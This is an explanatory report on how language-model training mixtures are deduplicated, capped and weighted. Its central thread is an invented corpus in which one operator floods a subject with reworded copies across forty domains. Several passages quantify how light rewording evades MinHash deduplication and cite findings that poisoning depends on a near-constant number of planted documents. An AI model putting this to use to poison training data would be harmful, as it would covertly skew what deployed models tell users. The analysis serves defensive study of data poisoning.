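# Deduplication, source caps and independence weighting in language model training data

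## What a training mixture is and how one contributor can count many times

A training mixture is the collection of texts used to train a language model, together with the weights that set how often each part of the collection appears during training. Training consists of having the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens of existing text, and adjusting it a little after each batch of predictions. What the model can tell a user about a subject therefore depends largely on which texts about that subject were in the mixture and how often they appeared. The collections are too large for anyone to read through, so developers use automatic rules to decide their make-up. Those rules also determine how much each contributor counts, often without anyone intending it.

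A few contributors who publish under common direction could influence the answers that millions of people get from a language model, if the rules for its training mixture give their texts a lot of weight. Those people can rarely see which texts an answer is based on. Many developers also start from the same data. Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the public web, cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report which found that 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's data.

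### From web page to training run

The process begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. In two weeks of August 2026, Common Crawl's crawler saved 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered website names, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). Only 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new, so earlier crawls had already visited roughly two thirds of them. A developer who pools several years of these archives starts with many copies of the same pages.

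No crawler can fetch everything, so its rules for choosing pages are in effect a first round of weighting. In the mailing-list thread *URL seeds?* (2024), Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl describes its selection as a stratified sample. Each registered domain is a stratum, and the number of pages sampled from it depends on its harmonic centrality, a score for how few links separate it from the rest of the web. The crawler also limits how many pages it takes from each website, as the thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* explains. An operator with forty domains therefore has forty allowances, though domains with few links pointing to them get small ones. The crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change (Common Crawl, 2026), so it probably captures a busy news site more often than a reference archive finished years ago.

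Text extraction software then strips out menus, advertisements and page code, leaving the main text. The result is a document, which in web corpora usually means the text from a single web address. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 365 million such documents in C4, an early public web corpus. Filters then discard spam, adult pages, fragments and text in unwanted languages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filters that reduced 252.6 billion web documents from 104 crawls to 38.8 billion.

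Deduplication, which removes exact and near copies of documents, reduced that to 9.7 billion. Exact copies alone made up 67% of what passed the filters. The proportion was higher in *CuraWeb* (2026), a pipeline that removes exact copies at an earlier stage. Only 41.4 billion of its 184.9 billion documents, from twelve years of crawls, were distinct.

How many times an article counts also depends on the scope of deduplication. FineWeb, a widely used family of web corpora, is deduplicated within each crawl but not across crawls. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from these corpora and calculated that deduplication across the whole collection would have left 58 million. The average article therefore counts about twice because repeated crawls collected it again.

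Weighting and sampling are the last steps. Developers differ more in their tools than in the order of the stages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes training on 20.7 trillion tokens, also reports extraction, followed by cleaning and deduplication, and then another round of filtering by models that score quality.

### Weights, sampling and repeated passes

Sampling means drawing documents from the collection until the training budget runs out. If document *i* carries the weight wᵢ, the probability that any one draw picks it is its weight over the sum of all the weights:

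pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where *n* is the number of documents. With equal weights every document has the same chance, 1/*n*, and a contributor's chance of supplying the next document is simply its share of the documents. Over *T* draws, document *i* turns up *T* × pᵢ times on average. That may be several times, or, in a collection larger than the budget, less than once.

Developers usually assign weights to large collections, such as web crawl, books and news, and rarely to individual documents. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement, in which the weights sum to 1 and each sets how often training draws on its collection. If every document in a collection is equally likely to be drawn, a document's probability is the collection's weight divided by the number of documents in it. If two collections each have a weight of 0.1, but one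 has a thousand documents and the other a hundred thousand, a document in the smaller collection is drawn a hundred times as often as one in the larger.

Developers measure a training mixture in tokens because documents vary in length from a few lines to a whole book. A contributor with long documents therefore has a larger share of the tokens than of the documents. If developers want more tokens from a collection than it holds, training repeats the text, and each complete trip through it is called a pass, or epoch. In Olmo 3, a set of mathematical web pages held 34.1 billion tokens and supplied 152 billion to the final mixture, about four and a half passes. Wikipedia and Wikibooks held 3.69 billion and supplied 2.51 billion, less than one pass. For general web text, the developers scored each document for quality, let the best appear up to seven times, and set the weight of the worst to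 zero. This partly restored the repetition that deduplication had removed, but the developers now chose which documents to repeat. If deduplication left one copy each of two documents, training could use one of them seven times and the other not at all.

### What could count as one source

The sampling formula assigns a probability to each document. A contributor's weight in the mixture is the sum of the probabilities of all its documents, so calculating it requires deciding who the contributor is.

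"Domain" has two meanings in this field. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the parts into which it divides a dataset, such as science or fashion, and explains in a footnote that it calls websites "URL domains". Parmar and colleagues likewise call finance and law domains. To avoid confusion, this report uses "web domain" for a registered website name such as example.org and everything beneath it, including news.example.org and shop.example.org, and "category" for a subject or type of text. A typical scheme has a few dozen categories, while a typical crawl has millions of web domains, most of them small. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues found 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

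At least five units could serve as the source. The page is the simplest. With the page as the unit, every document counts once, so whoever publishes most gets the most weight. The web domain is almost as easy to use, because it is part of the address, and it matches a single publisher often enough to be useful. But a forum or a code-sharing site gathers thousands of unrelated writers under one domain, and there the account is the better unit. One owner may also hold many domains. Li and colleagues list 640 state media outlets with 1,183 web addresses between them. Most of these outlets are open about who runs them, but other owners hide their role. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, justifies its filtering of Russian-language text partly by citing Portal Kombat, a coordinated network of more than 190 websites carrying pro-Russian propaganda, which the French government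 agency VIGINUM exposed in 2024.

The fifth unit is the origin, the person or organisation whose decision produced a text, however many sources carry it. When forty newspapers with different owners print the same news agency report, there are forty owners but one origin. Origin is arguably the closest unit to what a reader means by asking who stands behind a claim. It is also the hardest to recover, because it depends on provenance, the record of where a document came from and what happened to it afterwards, which web pages seldom carry. Dodge and colleagues observe that even a text's author is often impossible to establish from web-crawled data.

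### Share and absolute number

Once the unit is fixed, a developer can measure a contributor's presence by its share of the data or by the number of documents it supplies. Either can change without the other. Suppose a contributor supplies 200 of the 300 documents on a subject. If the developer adds 2,700 more by other people, the contributor's share falls from 67% to under 7%, but its number stays at 200. If the developer instead trains on a random half of the original 300, the share stays at about 67%, but the number falls to about 100.

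A contributor's share also depends on which documents are counted in the total. The same 200 documents would make up roughly one in 19 million of the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mixture, but could still be two thirds of everything it contains on their subject. In small languages, one contributor can supply a large share of the text across all subjects. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in the multilingual part of FineWeb.

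A contributor can also gain share without publishing anything new. Among the English state media pages that Li and colleagues examined, the proportion from outlets under government editorial control rose from about 60% to 93% between 2024 and mid-2025. They attribute the rise mainly to independent outlets starting to block crawlers. The number of pages from the controlled outlets changed far less.

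The distinction between a contributor's share of the data and the number of texts it supplies matters for leverage, meaning how much the contributor can change a model's behaviour through those texts. Share seems likely to govern the result when many texts compete to describe the same thing, but the number may matter more when a contributor plants something that no other text contradicts. Earlier experiments with poisoned documents, which someone places in training data to change the model's behaviour, fixed the attacker's percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead held the number of poisoned documents constant and found that this number largely decided the outcome.

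### An invented corpus

A small invented corpus allows a numerical comparison of the practices. It holds 300 documents on one subject, all of the same length and initially the same weight. One operator supplies 200 of them, spread over 40 web domains with five documents on each. All 200 derive from four base articles, with an average of 50 versions per article. A specialist archive on a single web domain supplies 60 documents, each recording a different fact that few other sources carry. The remaining 40 documents each come from a different, unrelated site.

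| Contributor | Documents | Share of documents | Web domains | Owners | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 200 | 67% | 40 | 1 | 4 |
| Specialist archive | 60 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Forty unrelated sites | 40 | 13% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 100% | 81 | 42 | 104 |

If every document has equal weight, the operator supplies two of every three documents that training draws on this subject. Its share is smaller in other units. It has almost half of the web domains, is one of 42 owners, and supplies four of the 104 separately written texts. The archive holds more than half of the separately written texts but only one of the 81 web domains, the same as each of the forty sites that supplied a single page.

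Developers and researchers disagree about what to do with a collection like this. Some think developers should choose the mixture, including how much repetition to keep, according to the resulting model's performance. Others would cap the number of documents or tokens each source may supply. Still others would count origins instead of documents, and give a group of sources less weight the more their texts depend on one another. Critics object that coordinated contributors can arrange their publishing to stay under any limit, and that the burden of such limits falls on the few sources that hold rare knowledge.

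## The view that model quality should set the mixture, and how deduplication works

Most developers who publish their training mixtures settle disagreements about them by experiment. They train small models on competing versions of the data, compare the results on benchmarks, and keep the version that does best. On this view, text should be included, or even repeated, if it improves the finished model, no matter who wrote it. Few developers defend this as a principle, but their procedures follow it. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, evaluated its filtering and deduplication by their combined effect on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus in many languages, compared models trained on 350 billion tokens in each of several test languages, with and without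 deduplication, to measure its effect.

The case for letting model quality set the mixture is strong. A training mixture exists to produce a useful model, and developers can measure how useful a model is, whereas they can rarely establish whether a website's owner is independent or honest. A rule based on authorship would also require someone to decide which authors deserve less weight, and a developer may have good reasons to avoid that role. Developers can also learn from experiments that a sensible-looking rule does harm, as has happened several times with deduplication. A defender of this view could add that if forty websites copying one another made a model worse, the tests would show it and the developer would remove the copies.

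That last argument holds only for what the benchmarks measure. *Olmo 3* prioritized benchmarks of science, medicine, mathematics and code, grouped them by the ability they measure, and dropped those whose scores were too noisy to guide decisions. Its largest data experiments used models with one billion parameters. A change in what a model says about one minor subject would probably not affect such scores. In the invented corpus, the developer might see the same benchmark results whether the operator supplied 67% of the documents on the subject or 4%.

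Deduplication affects which of those two figures applies more than any other practice does, although developers adopted it for other reasons. It covers several techniques, which differ in how similar two texts must be before a developer removes one.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

The technique that takes the least compute uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Identical texts always produce the same fingerprint, and different texts almost never do. The developer computes one fingerprint per document, sorts them, and keeps one document from each group that shares a fingerprint. This avoids comparing the documents with one another, so the method works on hundreds of billions of pages. But changing a single character produces an entirely different fingerprint, so the method keeps both copies of an article if the dates at the bottom differ.

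A second technique finds passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, did this with a suffix array. They joined all the documents into one long sequence and sorted all its suffixes alphabetically, a suffix being the text from any position to the end. For "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do, so one scan down the list finds every repetition. When two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens, the program deleted it from one of them and kept the rest of that document.

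This procedure removed 7.18% of the tokens in C4, the early web corpus. A 61-word sentence advertising wedding designs occurred 61,036 times. Lee and colleagues also point out a drawback they did not measure. Credit lines and other attributions often recur across documents, so the procedure may delete the attribution and keep the content. A developer who later wanted to trace a text's source would then have lost one of the few clues in it.

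### Near copies

Most copying on the web leaves small differences, such as a new headline or another town's name. To find these copies, developers treat each document as a set of n-grams, the overlapping sequences of *n* words (or tokens) that it contains. The similarity of two documents A and B is then the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

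The Jaccard similarity of two documents runs from 0 if they share no n-grams to 1 if they have the same n-grams. Calculating it for every pair is impractical, since a billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, replaces each document's set of n-grams with a short signature from which a program can estimate the similarity.

To build the signature, the program applies a hash function to every n-gram in a document and records only the smallest resulting number. It repeats this with many different hash functions. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. A good hash function works like a random shuffle, so every n-gram in the combined set A ∪ B is equally likely to receive the smallest number. The two documents' smallest numbers match exactly when that n-gram occurs in both. The chance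 of a match is therefore the number of shared n-grams divided by the number in the combined set, which is J.

Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing all the signatures. The program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and treats two documents as possible duplicates only if they agree on every number in at least one band. With similarity *s*, they agree on all of one band with probability sʳ, and they fail to agree on any of the *b* bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the program pairs them is therefore:

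P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

FineWeb2 used 14 bands of 8 numbers. If two documents have a similarity of 0.75, the chance that any given band matches is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The chance that none of the 14 bands match is about 0.90¹⁴, or 0.23, so the program pairs the documents 77% of the time. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which gives almost the same result at 0.75, but the chance of pairing rises much more steeply around that similarity.

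| Jaccard similarity | Chance of pairing, 14 bands of 8 (*FineWeb2*) | Chance of pairing, 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The sharper boundary requires 9,000 numbers per document instead of 112. Lee and colleagues also checked each possible match with a slower measure, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. They then linked all matching documents into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C are rather different. Deduplication keeps one document from each cluster. Developers choose which one to keep, and Olmo 3's developers kept the newest.

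MinHash is good at catching text that has been copied with few changes. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), a report on another large web corpus, singles out licences that are identical except for the names, and filler text that many websites carry to attract search engines. In the tests in *LSHBloom* (2024), the n-gram methods from two well-known corpora found more of the true duplicates than MinHash did, but they also wrongly flagged more documents, particularly when duplicates made up only 10% or 20% of the collection.

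Light editing can get a copy past MinHash. A 500-word article contains 496 five-word sequences. If an editor replaces one word in every twenty, each of the 25 replacements breaks five sequences. The original and the edited version then share 371 of 621 sequences, a similarity of 0.60, and MinHash with FineWeb2's settings pairs them about one time in five. Two edited versions that change different words share only 246 of 746 sequences, and MinHash pairs them about 0.2% of the time. If an operator published fifty such versions and withheld the original, almost all of them would probably remain after deduplication.

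If the operator's 200 documents in the invented corpus are near-verbatim copies of the four base articles, deduplication keeps only four of them in a corpus of 104, and the operator's share falls from 67% to 3.8%. If the operator has reworded each version past the threshold, all 200 remain and its share stays at 67%.

### Copies in meaning

Developers can also compare documents by meaning. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, called a vector, and documents about the same things receive similar vectors. Developers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Removing one document from every pair above some threshold would in principle catch a reworded article that shares few sequences with the original.

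*CuraWeb*, whose developers work at the Chinese company Meituan, gives unusually detailed figures for this step. After filtering, MinHash reduced 23.3 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and comparing embeddings then reduced those to 6.42 billion. Much of what MinHash missed came from templates, such as salary calculators with a separate page for every American state. Some clusters held hundreds of thousands of documents. Trial models trained without the embedding step performed worse.

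The step also made many mistakes. The developers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label a sample of document pairs as redundant or not. Even among pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% were not duplicates, and between 0.90 and 0.92, 85% were not. Specialist documents are especially likely to be mistaken for duplicates, because texts in one technical field share so much vocabulary that their embeddings lie close together. The archive in the invented corpus holds 60 such documents.

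CuraWeb's developers therefore stopped deleting documents because of a single match. Each match now adds points to a document's score, from 2 for the weakest to 8 for the strongest, and they delete the document only if its score passes 10. This lowered the false positive rate to 28% in the highest band and 44% in the lowest. Those rates are still high for a procedure that deletes text, and they depend on one AI model's judgement of what counts as redundant.

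### Why developers adopted deduplication

Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that near copies made up 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, even though the compilers of both had already tried to remove duplicates. Many of the news duplicates were the same article on several sites with slightly different formatting, including agency reports that differed only in the opening line. Most clusters of near copies in C4 were pairs, but the largest contained 250,933 documents.

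Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 dataset, one on a version without near copies, and one on a version without repeated passages. When the models generated text without a prompt, 1.93% of the first model's tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data, compared with 0.19% for the second model and 0.14% for the third. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and in some tests it lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 10%.

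The team also found that 4.6% of C4's test documents had a near copy in the training data, and for RealNews the figure was 14.4%. This matters to developers who choose their data by test results, because a model can do well on such documents by remembering them. Two existing models predicted the duplicated test documents better than those without a near copy.

A year later Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how the number of copies affects recall. They counted how often each sequence of 100 characters occurred in the training data, generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and checked how often the same sequences appeared in it. On average, a sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about a thousand times as often as a sequence with one, rather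 than the ten times as often that proportional recall would produce. The pattern held for different model sizes, sequence lengths and ways of generating text. Doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled how often sequences were reproduced at every level of duplication. A model trained on the deduplicated C4 reproduced about a twentieth as much of its training data as one trained on the original.

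These results suggest that the influence of repeated text can grow faster than its share of the data, so the sampling probabilities in the previous section may understate how much copying increases a text's influence. But the results concern verbatim recall, and they don't show that a claim with ten copies is a thousand times more likely to shape the model's answers to questions.

By 2022 deduplication was close to standard. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an open model, found only two larger publicly known models whose developers had clearly not deduplicated their data, though some reports gave too little detail to tell. It recommended deduplicating the data of any model meant for real use, even where benchmarks do not improve, because doing so reduces leaks of training data. This is a privacy argument, and a developer concerned only with model quality would have no reason to accept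 it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation but does not stop it altogether, and attributed the remaining memorisation to the approximations that any deduplication method needs at this scale.

### When removing more copies makes a model worse

If removing some copies helps, one might expect removing more to help more. The corpus in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) was built on this reasoning. Most developers at the time deduplicated each of their collections separately, but SlimPajama's builders also removed copies that appeared in different collections, which took 64 processor cores and 1.4 terabytes of memory.

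In experiments on FineWeb, by contrast, deduplicating each crawl separately produced better models than removing copies across all the crawls together. The developers then tried gentler ways to remove copies across crawls, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. Starting from 20 trillion tokens, they tried keeping one document per web address, which removed 71.5% of the tokens. They also tried keeping one copy of every repeated line, in two versions, and one copy of every repeated block of three lines. These variants removed between 77.8% and 85%. Every method produced worse models, and the developers went back to deduplicating crawl by crawl.

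One plausible explanation is that pages found in many crawls have stayed online for years and may be better than average. Removing copies across crawls removes the extra weight these pages get from repeated crawling, so pages that appeared once and vanished make up a larger share of the data.

Tests on DCLM, another large open corpus, also suggest that leftover duplicates can be harmless. Its developers split the data into 100 parts and removed duplicates only within each part. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that running MinHash over the whole finished corpus would have removed 85% of its documents, yet the duplicates did not seem to hurt performance. The figure is high partly because the developers had used a different n-gram technique, which does not define duplicates the same way as MinHash, and partly because they had split the data. When they rebuilt an existing corpus by running MinHash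 separately on 16 parts, a single pass over the whole corpus still marked 45% of the documents for removal.

The result can reverse in a narrow field. *Primus* (2025) selected 1.21 billion tokens of cybersecurity text from FineWeb, of which only 0.23 billion remained after deduplication. It then trained the same model for two passes on the deduplicated text and, separately, on an equally large random sample that still contained the copies. The deduplicated text gave clearly better results on cybersecurity questions. The two findings are compatible because a general web corpus has so much distinct text that copies need not displace anything, whereas in a sample of 0.23 billion tokens every copy takes the place of text the model has not seen. The subject in the invented corpus, with 300 documents, is much closer to the second case.

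In FineWeb2's tests, the benefit of deduplication also differed from language to language, with no visible relation to how much text each language had. Deduplication doesn't seem to change how much deliberate repetition a model can use. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on 100 million tokens did best after 59 passes, whether or not the text had gone through additional deduplication.

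The newest open corpora have returned to thorough removal. Olmo 3's developers applied exact hashing, MinHash and a suffix array in turn, and CuraWeb's developers added embeddings. CuraWeb's developers also compared several corpora by training identical three-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each. CuraWeb averaged 48.1% across ten benchmarks, DCLM 46.3%, and Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, 45.3%. DCLM, which has the most leftover copies of the three, thus scored between two corpora with far fewer. The corpora also differ in filtering and sampling, and CuraWeb's own developers ran the comparison, so it is weak evidence about the effect of deduplication alone. Still, the results make it hard to argue that removing more copies reliably produces a better model.

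### The number of copies as a sign of quality

Some developers remove duplicate documents but keep a count of the copies. People tend to copy what they find useful, so a high count may identify good text. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model, describes such a scheme for web pages. A document found two to five times counts three times in training. The weight rises to 5 for up to a hundred copies, 8 for up to a thousand, and 10 beyond that. The model's developers call duplication only an indirect indicator of quality and chose the weights by rule of thumb, with some guidance from small experiments. The weights still have a large effect on the training mixture. Web documents that had at least one duplicate supply 21.5% of it, and those without supply 5.7%.

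FineWeb2 also repeats documents according to their duplicate counts, a method called rehydration. This improved the models even in languages where deduplication alone had achieved little. Olmo 3 based repetition on a quality score instead, and found that repeating the best text worked better than discarding everything below a cut-off and treating the rest alike.

A duplicate count is the same whether fifty editors each chose to reprint an article or one operator published it fifty times. In the invented corpus, K2-V2's weighting would give each of the four base articles a weight of 5, so the operator would hold 20 of the 120 units of weight.

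| Treatment of the invented corpus | Operator's weight | Total weight | Operator's share | Archive's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 200 | 300 | 67% | 20% |
| Near-verbatim copies removed | 4 | 104 | 3.8% | 58% |
| Near-verbatim copies removed, then weighted by duplicate count | 20 | 120 | 17% | 50% |
| Copies reworded past the threshold | 200 | 300 | 67% | 20% |

The operator's 17% is well below its original share, because K2-V2's weights rise far more slowly than the number of copies. But it is more than four times the share that deduplication alone would have left, and the entire increase came from the operator copying its own text.

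### Fitting the weights to performance

Developers also rely on experiments to set the weights of large collections and categories. Early teams chose these weights by judgement. DoReMi, a method that Google researchers and colleagues published in 2023, automated the choice. It first trains a small reference model. It then trains a second small model, repeatedly raising the weight of categories in which this model predicts text much worse than the reference does. The average weights from that second run become the mixture for the large model. The method thus gives more weight to categories where the model can still improve, and less to those that a small model already predicts well or cannot learn to predict better.

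RegMix, from 2024, treats the problem as one of prediction. Researchers train many very small models, each on a different random mixture, and record the loss, the error in predicting text, that each one reaches. A regression then estimates loss as a function of the weights:

L ≈ f(w₁, w₂, …, wₖ)

where *k* is the number of categories. The researchers calculate the result for a great many mixtures they never tried and choose the one with the lowest predicted loss. Wettig and colleagues applied this to the web by first sorting pages into topics and formats, so that the procedure could give more weight to, say, science or tutorials. Olmo 3's developers also set the proportions of their web text by topic, relying on tests with small models. Because small models score at chance on many benchmarks, they measured how much probability each model assigned to the correct answer, which improves gradually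 even while the scores stay flat.

All of these methods assign weights to categories, and using them to weight individual websites or owners would be impractical. Each additional category requires more trial runs, because the regression has another coefficient to estimate. This is manageable for a few dozen topics but not for tens of millions of registered web domains, and the effect of adding or removing one small website would be too small to distinguish from benchmark noise. The methods also don't change the balance between contributors within a category. If the developer doubles the weight of the subject in the invented corpus, the operator and the archive both appear twice as often, and the operator still supplies 67% of the documents drawn.

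CuraWeb's sampling comes closer to a correction. Its developers group documents into about 49,000 clusters by their embeddings and give each document a diversity score, which is lower in dense clusters. A document's combined rating is 40% diversity and 60% quality. Two hundred versions of four articles would probably form dense clusters and lose some weight. Sixty specialist documents with the same vocabulary might also lose weight, because the score doesn't depend on who published them.

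### What inexact copies add

A reworded copy that survives deduplication may have less effect than an exact one. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured the difference in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, inserted them into training data together with altered versions, and continued training four existing models with up to a few billion parameters. They then tested how reliably they could tell from a model's predictions whether it had been trained on a passage. By repeating the experiment with different numbers of exact copies, they could express the effect of each altered version as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy.

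In the two models for which Shilov and colleagues give figures, a version with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Full paraphrases by other language models counted for 0.13 to 0.34, and those that kept more of the original word sequences counted for more. Replacing words with sensible alternatives instead of random ones made only a small difference. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models mainly remembered wording and that shared meaning added little.

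For the operator in the invented corpus, each reworded version would therefore count for less than an exact copy. If the figures for short paraphrased passages carried over to whole articles, fifty versions of an article would count for as much as 6.5 to 17 exact copies, still far more than the single copy that deduplication would have left if all fifty were identical. Fifty lightly edited versions, at 0.60 each, would count for as much as 30 exact copies, and by the calculation for the 500-word article, replacing as little as 5% of the words can be enough to avoid detection.

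Near-duplicates are common even in corpora that have already been deduplicated. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each occurred about a thousand times in SlimPajama and searched for altered versions. On average, each passage had about 4,000 altered versions that differed from it by no more than 14 edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. The researchers estimated that if a developer also deleted every repeated sequence of 50 tokens, as Lee and colleagues had done, about 2,500 versions per passage would remain within 20 edits and 6,000 within 30.

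Larger models may respond more to meaning. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient for each of 1,000 web documents with the gradient for its translation into Chinese, French or German. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it would adjust the model's parameters. In weak models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those of unrelated English documents, but they became consistently more similar in stronger models. The more capable a model is, the closer it thus comes to learning the same thing from a text and its translation, even though the two share hardly any words.

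Their paper gives a formula for the resulting loss of variety. Let w_z be the share of training documents that carry the meaning *z*, and let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how far the model's updates for two versions of the same meaning coincide. Then *n* documents drawn at random are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff), where K_eff = 1 / Σ w_z²

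In the invented corpus, each of the operator's four articles makes up a sixth of the documents, and each of the other 100 texts makes up one three-hundredth. K_eff is then about 8.9, although the corpus contains 104 separately written texts. With ρ at 0.1, 300 draws are equivalent to about 69 independent documents, and with ρ at 0.5 to only about 17. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions. Kazdan and colleagues also had to simplify when they tested the damage from repetition in actual training runs. They used exact repeats and models of at most 344 million parameters, because models that recognise translations were too large to train for the experiment.

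The two papers do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Shilov and colleagues tested whether small models remember a particular wording, and they acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might remember meaning better. Kazdan and colleagues measured the direction of learning. Versions that push a model in the same direction waste a developer's training, but they help the operator that wrote them because each version reinforces the last. If the trend continues, paraphrases and translations that no comparison of wording can detect will become more useful to the operator as models improve.

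## The view that every source should have a limit

A cap limits how many documents or tokens one source may supply. Unlike deduplication, it does not depend on texts being similar, so a source that has reached its limit gains nothing by publishing another version of an article. On this view, the limit should apply regardless of the source's quality score.

A quality score usually rates one document at a time, so forty good documents from one publisher score as well as forty from forty publishers. Yet even a careful publisher makes mistakes, leaves things out and has interests of its own. If it supplies most of the text on a subject, the rest of the data can do little to correct it. A cap also spares developers from having to judge who deserves trust, because the same number applies to a university and to a propaganda site. And it comes with a simple guarantee. If source *i* has nᵢ documents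 and the cap is *K*, the source keeps min(nᵢ, K) of them, and its share of the mixture is at most:

K / (min(n₁, K) + … + min(nₘ, K))

where *m* is the number of sources. If 50 sources reach the cap, none of them can hold more than 2%.

Developers have mostly adopted caps for a different reason, to keep large collections from crowding out small ones, and they chose the caps that improved test results. The best evidence is therefore about datasets, languages and visual concepts, with little about websites or owners.

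### Hard caps on datasets

A developer can apply a hard cap by deleting everything above the limit, or by keeping all the text and drawing from it less often. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5 model, took the second route. Its authors wanted to train one model on a huge collection of unlabelled text together with much smaller sets of exercises, such as translation and question answering. Sampling in proportion to size would have filled almost the whole of training with unlabelled text. They therefore calculated the proportions as if no dataset had more than *K* examples. If dataset *m* has eₘ examples, the probability of drawing from it is:

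rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σ min(eₙ, K)

where the sum runs over all the datasets. Suppose three datasets hold 1,000,000, 10,000 and 1,000 examples. Without a cap the largest supplies 98.9% of the draws. With *K* at 10,000, the two larger ones supply 48% each and the smallest 5%.

The T5 experiments compared several values of *K* with equal sampling from every dataset and with a softer rule based on square roots. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. The last column shows scores for translation from English to French.

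| Mixing rule | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 76.13 | 63.37 | 76.51 | 34.31 |
| K = 65,536 | 80.45 | 69.95 | 77.25 | 34.99 |
| K = 262,144 | 81.67 | 67.94 | 78.17 | 35.19 |
| K = 1,048,576 | 80.80 | 67.38 | 80.36 | 36.93 |
| K = 2,097,152 | 79.83 | 65.10 | 79.50 | 37.22 |
| Square root | 81.90 | 69.92 | 79.42 | 36.72 |

Most tasks had a best value of *K* within the range, but that value differed between tasks. GLUE peaked at about 262,000 and SQuAD at about a million, while translation into French, which had a very large dataset, improved with every increase. Equal sampling, the most severe way of levelling the datasets, did worst on every measure in the table. A model first trained on unlabelled text and then tuned separately for each task beat all these mixtures on all four measures, so the experiment shows which caps lost the least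 performance relative to that approach.

Hard caps soon became common for collections of exercises. FLAN, a 2021 Google model trained to follow instructions, took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and gave no dataset extra sampling weight for examples beyond 3,000. *ExT5* (2021) combined 107 English tasks totaling 18 million examples, and counted no dataset as larger than 300,000 examples.

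### Soft caps and limits on repetition

A soft cap lets a source's weight keep growing with its size, but more and more slowly. The usual method raises the size to a power below 1. With the square root, a source that publishes four times as much doubles its weight. Developers of multilingual models use this method to balance languages, and they express the power as 1/τ, where τ is a "temperature". If language *l* makes up a share pₗ of the data, the probability of drawing from it is:

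qₗ = pₗ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the languages keep their natural shares, and as τ grows the shares approach equality. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the values earlier models used, from 1.43 for multilingual BERT to 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5.

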